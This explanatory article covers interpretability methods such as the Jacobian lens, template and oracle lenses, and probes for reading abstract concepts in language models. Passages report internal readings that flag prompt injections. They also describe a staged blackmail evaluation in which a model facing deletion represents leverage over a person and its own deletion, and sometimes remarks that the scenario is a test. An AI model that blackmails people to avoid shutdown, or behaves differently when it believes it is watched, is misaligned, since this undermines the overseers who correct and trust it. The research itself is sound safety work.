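# Abstract concepts inside language models: faces, code bugs and prompt injections in the middle layers

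## What an internal concept is, and what "abstract" and "persistent" mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Between the input and the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts such as a face, a mistake or a country. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, look for these patterns and test what they do. Some patterns stand for things that are not mentioned in either the input or the output.

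Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, put six examples side by side. The authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave six prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied a method called the Jacobian lens, which turns the model's internal numbers at one point into a list of words that those numbers make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Partway through the model's processing, the lists held words for:

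- a face, where the prompt showed one drawn in text characters;
- an error, where the prompt was code with a bug that nobody had pointed out;
- the biological function of a protein, where the prompt gave only its sequence of letters;
- a prompt injection (text that someone plants in material a model reads, in order to manipulate it), where the prompt contained suspicious search results;
- the unspoken steps of a reasoning problem;
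- the unspoken steps of a mathematics problem.

The list included "ERROR" for the buggy code and "injection" and "fake" for the search results, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work. None of these assessments appears in the text itself.

Gurnee and colleagues borrow their framing from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in humans. In this theory, information becomes available for speech and reasoning once it enters a small shared channel that many brain systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models are conscious, and the findings about faces, code bugs and prompt injections do not depend on the answer.

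### Where a concept sits

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Claude models, for example, split "crookedly" into "cr", "ook" and "edly". For each token, the model keeps one long vector, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. Some of the information in that update comes from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token.

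The residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token at the last layer. Anything the model works out, such as the presence of a bug, has to show up in the layers between. Gurnee and colleagues number depth from 0 to 100, and they found that the lens gives meaningful readings in Sonnet 4.5 from about 38 to about 92. They call these the workspace layers.

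Nanda (2026), who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a good argument in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* for expecting concepts in the residual stream even before looking for them. A model that answers (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out any steps needs to hold a seven somewhere, although seven is in neither the question nor the answer. The residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, so the seven should be there. Nanda also describes how a model processing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" looks up "basketball", along with "Chicago" and other facts, at the token "Jordan", before the sentence mentions a sport. Many later computations might need "basketball", so it is efficient for the model to store it in one consistent form that all of them can read. A concept that only one part of the model writes and only one other part reads might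 not get such a shared form.

The consistent form is, to a good approximation, a direction in the space of possible activations. A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with "face" as the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "error" as the direction (0.6, −0.8). An activation that holds "face" at strength 3 and "error" at strength 1 is then

3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3, 1).

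Each of the activation's two numbers depends on both "face" and "error". We can recover a concept's strength by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, then adding the results. For "face" this gives 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3, and for "error" 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. This recovers both strengths exactly because the two directions are perpendicular.

Two dimensions have no room for a third perpendicular direction. If "protein" is placed at (0, 1), the same activation gives it a reading of 1, even though the activation contains no protein. Real models appear to have a little of this interference. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so a "face"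 of strength 3 leaves a false trace of about 0.05 on an unrelated concept. A hundred such concepts at once would leave a trace of about 0.5, so the scheme works only while few concepts are active at a time. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues likewise write that concepts can share dimensions without interference as long as they are sparse.

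Single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, can still be useful places to look for concepts, although superposition is often taken to rule them out. A concept need not line up with one neuron, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time, give as sparse a description as the learned dictionaries of directions that researchers had adopted to replace them.

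### Reading a concept and changing it

Reading a concept from an activation establishes a correlation between a pattern in the activation and some property of the input. The pattern might have no effect on the output, a possibility Anthropic compares to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To find out, researchers change the pattern and see whether the output changes too. The toy activation (3, 1) can illustrate the three common ways of doing this.

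- **Steering** adds more of a concept's direction. Two extra units of "error" turn (3, 1) into (4.2, −0.6), which reads as "face" 3 and "error" 3.
- **Ablation** removes a concept. Without "face", the activation becomes (0.6, −0.8), which is "error" alone.
- **A swap** exchanges the strengths of two concepts and leaves everything else in place. "Face" drops to 1, "error" rises to 3, and the activation becomes (2.6, −1.8).

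After the change, the remaining layers run as usual. In one experiment Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby", so these directions affect the answer rather than only reflecting it.

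Interventions can mislead too. The directions researchers find are approximate, and Nanda expects the error to matter more when they push on a direction than when they only read it. An ablation may remove only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also increases the effect on whatever else the direction contains. A large enough change in any direction can disturb a model, so a convincing experiment needs a control, such as a change of equal size in an unrelated direction.

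Still, a readable label without any intervention is much weaker evidence than it looks. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, points out that a list containing "spider" seems convincing because the reader already knows the intended answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that they cannot interpret the top words at some positions, and they do not know whether these words are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they fail to recognize. Someone who scans many lists and remembers the meaningful ones will overrate the evidence.

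A plausible label can also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that responds to hoaxes and April Fools' papers. A feature is one of the many directions that a sparse autoencoder, a kind of network, learns from a model's activations. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. Here those were scientific and technical passages, on subjects such as nuclear physics, graph algorithms and the expansion rate of the universe, so "technical exposition" would have seemed reasonable. The Jacobian lens instead gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the same direction.

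To decide between the labels, researchers suppressed the feature while the model worked through a staged blackmail scenario. The model remarked that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. This favors the second label, though not decisively. Nanda's simpler explanation for experiments of this kind is that the intervention may make the model less likely to write certain words, which would affect everything it writes afterwards.

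### Four claims about a concept

When someone reports that a model "knows" a piece of code is broken, they may mean that the model's concept of broken code is abstract, persistent or general, or that the model uses it. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true of a concept without the others being true.

A concept is **abstract** if it neither echoes the input words nor predicts the next token. One check is whether the word for it appears in the prompt or among the model's likely next tokens. If it does, the reading may be only an echo or a prediction. Passing this check is not enough to show that a concept is abstract. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only one word of a list, "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". These words were not in the text, but they are associations with "shark" and hardly an assessment of anything.

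A better test changes the situation and keeps the rest of the wording fixed. Gurnee and colleagues wrote two versions of a message from a user who has taken Tylenol and whose pain is gone, one with a standard dose of 1,000 mg and the other with a dangerous 8,000 mg. They read the lens at the same later word, "is", in both. The lens gave "safe" and "safely" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the dangerous one. An association with the drug or with pain would have produced the same words for both doses. This happened in the base model, which was trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. Its lens words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

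**Persistent** means that the concept stays active over several layers or over many successive tokens. These are separate properties, so anyone claiming persistence should specify which one they mean. Gurnee and colleagues measured persistence over tokens by checking how often the lens's top word at one token is still the top word a few tokens later, compared with the same readings in shuffled order. The rate was close to the shuffled level in the early layers, well above it in the middle layers, and fell back towards it in the last ones. This is an average over many kinds of content, so it shows that middle layers tend to carry lasting concepts, but not whether a particular concept such as "bug" lasts. A "bug" reading that appears at one token and is gone at the next would be evidence that it doesn't.

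An abstract concept can be brief. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list around depth 71, and 42 replaced it around depth 79. A concept could also be persistent without being abstract, such as a topic word that stays active throughout a text only because the text keeps repeating it.

**General** means that the same direction is active for different inputs, languages or media. To test this, researchers find the direction with one kind of input and check whether it is also active on another. One sparse autoencoder feature in Sonnet 4.5 has "limit" as its top word in several spellings and languages, and it is active on phrases as different as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". A direction for "bug" that was active on faulty Python but not on the same fault in another programming language would fail this test.

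A stricter version of the test requires the same intervention to work across tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but across a wider set of concepts such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Swaps between countries almost always worked, while swaps between number words always failed at ordinary strength. Generality therefore has to be shown separately for each concept.

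A concept is **used** if the model's output depends on it, which only an intervention can show. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from activations, cannot show this, however accurate it is. *J-Space* explains that a probe establishes that the information can be decoded, but the model may still not use it. The most persuasive interventions change an answer that depends on the concept but does not name it. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, but it answers 6 when "spider" is replaced with "ant" inside the model. Merely pushing the model to say "ant" would not produce a 6.

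Whether a model uses a concept also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. So the concept was equally readable in all three tasks, but the model relied on that representation of it in only the first two.

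The absence of a word from the lens readings does not show that the model lacks the corresponding information. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, which requires tracking the number of characters. Yet no numbers appear in the lens until someone asks for the count.

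## The Jacobian lens: reading unspoken words from a middle layer

The words that appear in a lens reading depend partly on how the lens converts an activation into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects a weakness in the logit lens, an older and simpler method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Researchers write W_U for the fixed matrix that scores every token after the last layer. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before applying W_U, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, keeping their order. The logit lens applies these final steps to an activation h from a middle layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing:

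logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here "norm" is the rescaling. The method works well near the end of the model, where an activation is already close to the final one because only a few updates remain.

The logit lens works less well in earlier layers. *J-Space* includes a test on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers and downloadable weights, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers tested, the logit lens gave "been", "not" and "a", which could follow "has" in almost any sentence. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this weakness to the layers changing how the residual stream represents information as they add to it, so the direction for "spider" in a middle layer may not match the row for "spider" in W_U.

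The J-lens measures how the later layers translate one format into the other. Suppose we take a text, pick a layer ℓ and a token t, and change one number in the activation there by a tiny amount. When the remaining layers run, the final activation shifts slightly at token t and, through attention, at later tokens too. The shift divided by the size of the change is a derivative. Repeating this for every number in the middle activation, and for every number in the final activation at some token t′, gives a square table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's training data, and averaged them:

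J_ℓ = average, over texts and over all t and t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs of t and t′. In only 128 of them is t′ the same token as t, so nearly all the terms in the average describe effects on later text. The outcome is one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then apply to any activation from that layer. (For Sonnet 4.5, "final" means the last layer but one, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.) The reading is

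J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The J-lens would be the same as the logit lens if J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens gave "spiders" at layer 21 and kept it at the top of the list from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. The word appeared several layers earlier than with the logit lens, although this is only one prompt.

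Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many texts because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the use it makes of the concept in that prompt. Suppose a middle layer has a direction for "France". Increasing it makes "Paris" more likely in a sentence about capitals and "French" more likely in a sentence about languages. In every sentence, it also makes "France" itself a little more likely, now or later. To use invented numbers, suppose the effect is 2 on the word specific to that sentence and 1 on "France", and that we have five sentences, each with a different specific word that is unaffected in the other four. The Jacobian of any one sentence would rank its specific word first, but in the average over all five, each specific word scores 2/5 = 0.4 and "France" scores 1.

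With only 10 text sequences, the J-lens was already better than the logit lens at finding known intermediate concepts. Adding the other 990 brought modest gains.

The J-lens also benefits from averaging over later tokens. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda again uses the example of Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is rarely the token right after "Jordan", but it may well come up later, so a method based only on the next token is likely to miss it. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, versions of the J-lens restricted to the same token were only mildly better than the logit lens, and Nanda concludes that the later tokens explain most of the full J-lens's advantage.

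### A two-dimensional example

Take a model whose residual stream has two numbers and whose vocabulary has two words, and leave out the rescaling. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "face" and (0, 1) for "tree". Between the middle layer and the end, the model on average exchanges the two numbers:

J = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The activation in the middle layer is h = (0.2, 2). The logit lens multiplies it directly by the rows of W_U. "Face" scores 0.2 and "tree" scores 2, so it reads "tree", with a probability of about 86% after softmax. The J-lens first applies J:

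J h = (0 × 0.2 + 1 × 2, 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 2) = (2, 0.2)

Now "face" scores 2 and "tree" scores 0.2, so the reading is "face", again with a probability of about 86%. The logit lens gives the wrong answer because it treats the second number as standing for "tree", which is correct at the end of this model but not in the middle.

Each row of W_U J is the direction in the middle layer that stands for one word. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. Here the vector for "face" is (0, 1) and the vector for "tree" is (1, 0). A real model has one J-lens vector for every token in the vocabulary at every layer.

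A swap uses two of these vectors. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and find the strengths c with which they occur in h. Then exchange the two strengths and write the difference back:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. In the example, "face" has strength 2 and "tree" has strength 0.2, so c = (2, 0.2) and σ(c) − c = (−1.8, 1.8). The new activation is

h′ = (0.2, 2) − 1.8 × (0, 1) + 1.8 × (1, 0) = (2, 0.2)

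Applying J gives (0.2, 2), and the J-lens now reads "tree".

Real J-lens vectors overlap, so multiplying h by each one separately would count the shared part twice. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by using the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the strengths at which the two vectors add up most closely to h.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation, and in many different ways. Describing an activation as such a sum is therefore uninformative without further restrictions. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors in the sum, usually no more than k = 25, and no negative weights. The **J-space** is the set of activations that can be written this way. For any other activation, the nearest point in this set is its J-space component, and the difference is the remainder.

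In the two-dimensional example with k = 1, the J-space consists of two half-lines, the positive multiples of (0, 1) and of (1, 0). The nearest point to h = (0.2, 2) is (0, 2), which is "face" at strength 2 and accounts for 4 / 4.04, or 99%, of the squared length of h. The corresponding figure for Sonnet 4.5 is the share of activation variance that the J-space explains beyond a control set of random directions. It never exceeded 10% in the middle layers that Gurnee and colleagues measured.

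This small share depends on how much else is in the residual stream, and is hardly any guide to how much the J-space matters. Suppose the toy model had a third number that it used for bookkeeping, such as the position in the line, and that this number had no effect on "face" or "tree". With h = (0.2, 2, 20), the J-space share falls from 99% to about 1%, but the readings don't change. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove the general point that a direction the averaging selects may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. In one swap experiment, the J-space part of a concept's vector held only 6–7% of its variance, but swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector.

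The term has already drifted a little. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "J-space" refers instead to the workspace layers.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens, from 2023, also gives each layer its own linear map, but researchers train that map to predict the model's final output from the layer's activation. Its results are quite different from the J-lens's, although the two methods sound similar.

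To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts, on:

- word associations;
- facts that take two steps to find;
- questions in other languages;
- arithmetic with several operations;
- rhymes;
- misspelled words.

Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the expected output. The researchers applied each lens at one chosen token and recorded the best rank it gave the word for that concept across all layers. They combined these ranks into a score that reaches 1 if the word always ranks first.

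The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step facts and associations, and by a substantial margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and rhymes, because it predicts the next token, and the token after the chosen position in those two sets was only a full stop or a line break.

For example, on a prompt with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and ranked "Mars" lower. The choice of lens matters most in cases like the text-character face and the protein sequence. On those prompts, the logit lens gave mostly noise until the last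 few layers, while the tuned lens predicted blank space for the face and the next letter for the protein.

Nanda attributes the tuned lens's behaviour to its training objective, which is to predict the final state. Given an activation that represents basketball, the lens predicts what the model will probably represent at the end, including everything that later layers are likely to compute from basketball. The Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny increase in "basketball", which is too small to set off these further computations, so the reading stays closer to the present content of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage in the early layers comes almost entirely from a constant that it adds to every activation, regardless of the input.

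The J-lens directions also have larger effects on the output. For two-step facts, ablating the J-lens vector of the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer more often, in all three model sizes tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the other two lenses as largely useless for interventions. That seems too harsh, because ablating their directions still had about half the effect, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves recommend the logit lens as useful in practice.

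Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three methods at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a method that predicts the output well is a poor guide to the steps before it.

All of these tests use concepts that the researchers knew in advance and that have one-token names. The tests are fair for ranking the lenses, since all of them are limited to single tokens, but they don't measure how often the J-lens finds the right concept when nobody knows what to look for.

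### What the J-lens leaves out

The J-lens can only show single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens appears in pieces. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. In a transcript where the model considers blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext". Some concepts may be spread over so many tokens that no reader would recognize them.

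How serious this is depends on the model's vocabulary. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found four such tokens, with meanings like "what does it mean" and "this sentence", in the lens's readings of Qwen 3.6 27B on ambiguous text. At the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", for example, the phrases appeared first and "song" or "poem" shortly afterwards. These phrases are more abstract than most of what the lens finds in English, since they describe something about the text that the model has not yet resolved.

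The three researchers then steered the model away from these tokens. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unmodified model explained the pun, while the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts, the steered model recognized the context less often. But ablating the tokens had little effect, and steering at a single position had none. The team had also picked prompts on which the tokens were strongly present, and Nanda calls the results preliminary.

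A second limit is that the lens lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement about how many legs a spider has or to one about eight spiders, and the lens does not distinguish between them. At some positions the lists are also unreadable, and Gurnee and colleagues have no explanation for this.

In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all the lists are unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers hold no concepts that the model could put into words or hold them in a form that the J-lens fails to translate. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) give some support to the second possibility. They found that the error of the linear approximation in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B grows with distance from the final layer, so the lens would be least reliable in the early layers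 whatever they contain. But Gurnee and colleagues also report that the model's response to ambiguous words changes character at about the depth where the readings become meaningful, even on a measure that does not use the lens. This makes it less likely that the boundary is purely an artefact.

### The template lens and the oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions for concepts that take more than one token. For the **template lens**, they drew up a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages on varied subjects that avoid the word but end just where it would naturally come next. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last token, which gives a mean μ_w for each word. The word's direction is then

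t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Subtracting μ, the mean over all words, removes what the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and the small term λI keeps the inverse stable. This is a standard way to find the direction that best separates one group of points from the rest.

The template lens gave "blackmail" on the blackmail transcript. On a question whose unspoken step was photosynthesis, it gave the whole word, while the J-lens gave only "phot". When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swaps using the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. On 126 questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens got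 much worse as the words got longer, while the template lens stayed about the same.

The Jacobian lens has its own problems. It is closer to the tuned lens because it starts from contexts in which the model is about to say a word, and it sometimes skips to the answer in the same way. A few words turn up on a large share of transcripts where they have no apparent relevance, and the researchers deleted them from the list. Even in the final layer, the word the model was about to say was among the top ten in only 67% of cases. Each word also requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to put it on the list first.

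The **oracle lens** replaces the list with phrases proposed by a trained model. The researchers first train one model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template vector, and then freeze it. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given activation. Its reward is higher the more closely a nonnegative sum of the phrases' vectors reproduces the activation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling to give all directions equal weight.

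Some of the phrases show the structure that a list of words lacks. In the blackmail transcript, for example, the oracle produced "personal leverage over him" at an unremarkable token in an email signature. At most positions, the phrases looked like predictions of the upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar markers, they often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it wrote only things like "2 hours ago", so the phrase was not a prediction of the next words.

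These are selected examples, and a model that writes fluent phrases can make things up. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this risk is lower here than in similar methods because the frozen reconstructor cannot adapt to invented descriptions. The argument is reasonable, but they do not report how often the oracle is wrong. The method also requires training two extra models, whereas the J-lens needs only one matrix per layer.

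### Results on other models

The Claude models are closed to outside researchers, so independent checks have to use models with public weights. For the external commentary that Anthropic invited, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 sequences instead of 1,000. The results were mixed:

- Swapping a word changed the model's report of what it had in mind, but the effect was weak.
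- Telling the model to think of something while it copied a text had moderate success in bringing the concept into the readings.
- The prompt sets on other languages and misspelled words gave results like Anthropic's. The scores for associations looked poor, but the team counted them as a success, because its test accepted only one right word and related words ranked much higher.
- Rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks that mistakes by the team or the weaker model could be the reason.

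On two-step facts, the lens found the intermediate concepts and swapping them had some effect, but swapping the final answers directly always worked better. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" also partly changes "Paris", so the result is weaker evidence that the model reasons through the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many such pairs. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This is a good reply to the objection for Sonnet 4.5, but the objection still stands for Qwen.

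Other groups have used the lens without setting out to test it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the J-space decomposition to layers 19 to 30 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In an arithmetic task that tested whether the model would adopt a value shown to it, the readings included "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". According to the *Jacobian Lens* page on Neuronpedia, an interactive website for interpretability research, ready-made lenses are available for 36 open-weight models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. The site's developers noticed that swaps in the smaller models easily overshoot and work better when applied at fewer layers.

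The most negative result comes from the forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, whose author describes it as a beginner's project. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and at 22 of 23 layers on GPT-2 medium. The implementation seems sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J, and more data and different settings did not change the outcome.

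But the post measures how well each lens predicts the next token and the five tokens after it. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so losing on that measure does not contradict them. The result for the later tokens is a little harder to reconcile with their claim, because the J-lens averages over effects on later text. Still, a word often does not appear even when an activation makes it more likely. Testing the original claim would require prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the post has none, so it leaves open whether models this small form such concepts in a readable way.

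After the post's author set all but the largest 1% of the numbers in J to zero, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But its lists consisted of commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different top words over 60 prompts. A lens that always guesses common tokens can score well on a ranking, so the words themselves are worth checking.

### What the average measures

Some of the criticism is mathematical. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and in four open-weight models they show that it does not. This would seem to undermine the idea that J stands in for the later layers. Their answer is that the average is informative about something more specific. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three numbers:

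‖J v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of v's effect on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how steady that effect is over later tokens, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one direction raises the score for "face" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. Then a is 3 but ρ_c is 0, so the lens does not respond to it. A direction that raises the score by 1 everywhere gets a response of 1. The J-lens therefore favours concepts that have the same effect wherever they occur, and it can miss a concept whose effect is strong but depends on the context.

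Ostrow and colleagues confirmed on the four models that J-lens directions score higher than random ones on all three numbers. They take no position on whether these directions form a global workspace. But their result affects what the lens can tell us about persistence, because a method that favours steady effects across later tokens will tend to pick out lasting concepts, such as the topic of a document, and miss ones that change from word to word. J-lens readings alone therefore cannot show that most concepts in the middle layers are lasting.

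Yan and colleagues interpret the average, J, differently. They show that it is the best linear predictor of the model's average future final activation if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in language models are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this and derive a formula for the resulting error.

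The tuned lens is another reason to favor the objection. It is also a linear prediction of the final state, so if the equality held closely, the two lenses should behave alike. Only the J-lens takes later tokens into account, which could explain part of the difference. But even when restricted to the same token, the J-lens did slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts, while the tuned lens did worse.

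Whichever interpretation is right, a small share of the token pairs accounts for most of the average's size, as Yan and colleagues also found. Many of these are pairs of the same or neighbouring tokens, and others involve a few tokens that affect, or respond to, many others. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the combinations of layer and token at which the right intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The average count over the six prompt sets rose from 18.7 to 22.1, although it fell slightly for two-step facts. With only the strongest 1%, the average dropped to 16.5. So the standard recipe probably includes a good deal of noise, and there may be easy improvements left. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

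None of this shows how often the J-lens gives a misleading word. Nanda expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misinterpreting the lists, and would like someone to measure the rate. Nanda recommends using the lens early in an investigation to suggest possibilities nobody had thought of, then checking them with other techniques.

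## Sparse autoencoders, probes and written descriptions: other ways to find a concept

Checking a J-lens reading with a second method is most useful when the two methods have different weaknesses. The J-lens can only show words in the model's vocabulary. A probe isn't limited to those words, but the researcher has to choose the concept first and collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders don't require choosing a concept in advance, but their output takes more work to interpret.

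### Averages and probes

Averaging is the simplest way to find a direction for a concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's reference list of interpretability methods, illustrates it with a three-neuron model. A researcher gets the model to think about cats in various contexts, averages the activations and obtains, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). The researcher can then compare later activations with this "cat" direction.

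As with the template lens, researchers then subtract a second average, here taken over texts without the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the mean over 100 other concepts to get a difference-of-means vector.

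The subtraction removes only what the two sets of texts share. Suppose an activation has three numbers, which track whether the text is code, is in Python, and is about data analysis. If most of the Python examples are about data analysis and the JavaScript examples are not, the averages might be (6, 2, 3) for Python and (6, 0, 0) for JavaScript. The difference is (0, 2, 3), and the reading halfway between the two averages is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5. A JavaScript program for data analysis, (6, 0, 3), gets a reading of 9 and counts as Python. A Python web server, (6, 2, 0), gets 4 and counts as JavaScript. This "Python" vector mostly detects data analysis, but it would look accurate if tested on more examples like the original ones.

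A linear probe learns its direction w from labelled examples instead of taking a difference of averages. It turns an activation h into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels. If the examples include some Python web servers and some JavaScript for data analysis, training will lower the weight on the third number. If they don't, the probe can make the same mistake as the average.

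Probes also overfit easily. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 200 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that a probe has found a concept. A convincing test uses new examples, preferably on different subjects.

Recursive feature machines are a more elaborate way to find a direction from labelled examples. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, a team from MIT and the University of California San Diego used them to look for 512 concepts in several large models, and published the results in *Science* in February 2026. The concepts were fears (such as fear of marriage or buttons), kinds of expert, moods, preferences for places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. To find the concept "conspiracy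 theorist", the team would use 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that were not.

The method first fits a flexible predictor f, which judges a new activation by its similarity to the labelled ones. It then measures how strongly f responds to a small change in each number of the activation, and averages the result over the examples:

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

The method then fits f again with a new measure of similarity, based on M, that gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction more. If f rises by 3 per unit of one number and by 0.1 per unit of another, their entries in M are 9 and 0.01, so the first number counts 900 times as much in the next round's squared distances. After a few rounds, the method takes the direction with the largest weight in M to represent the concept.

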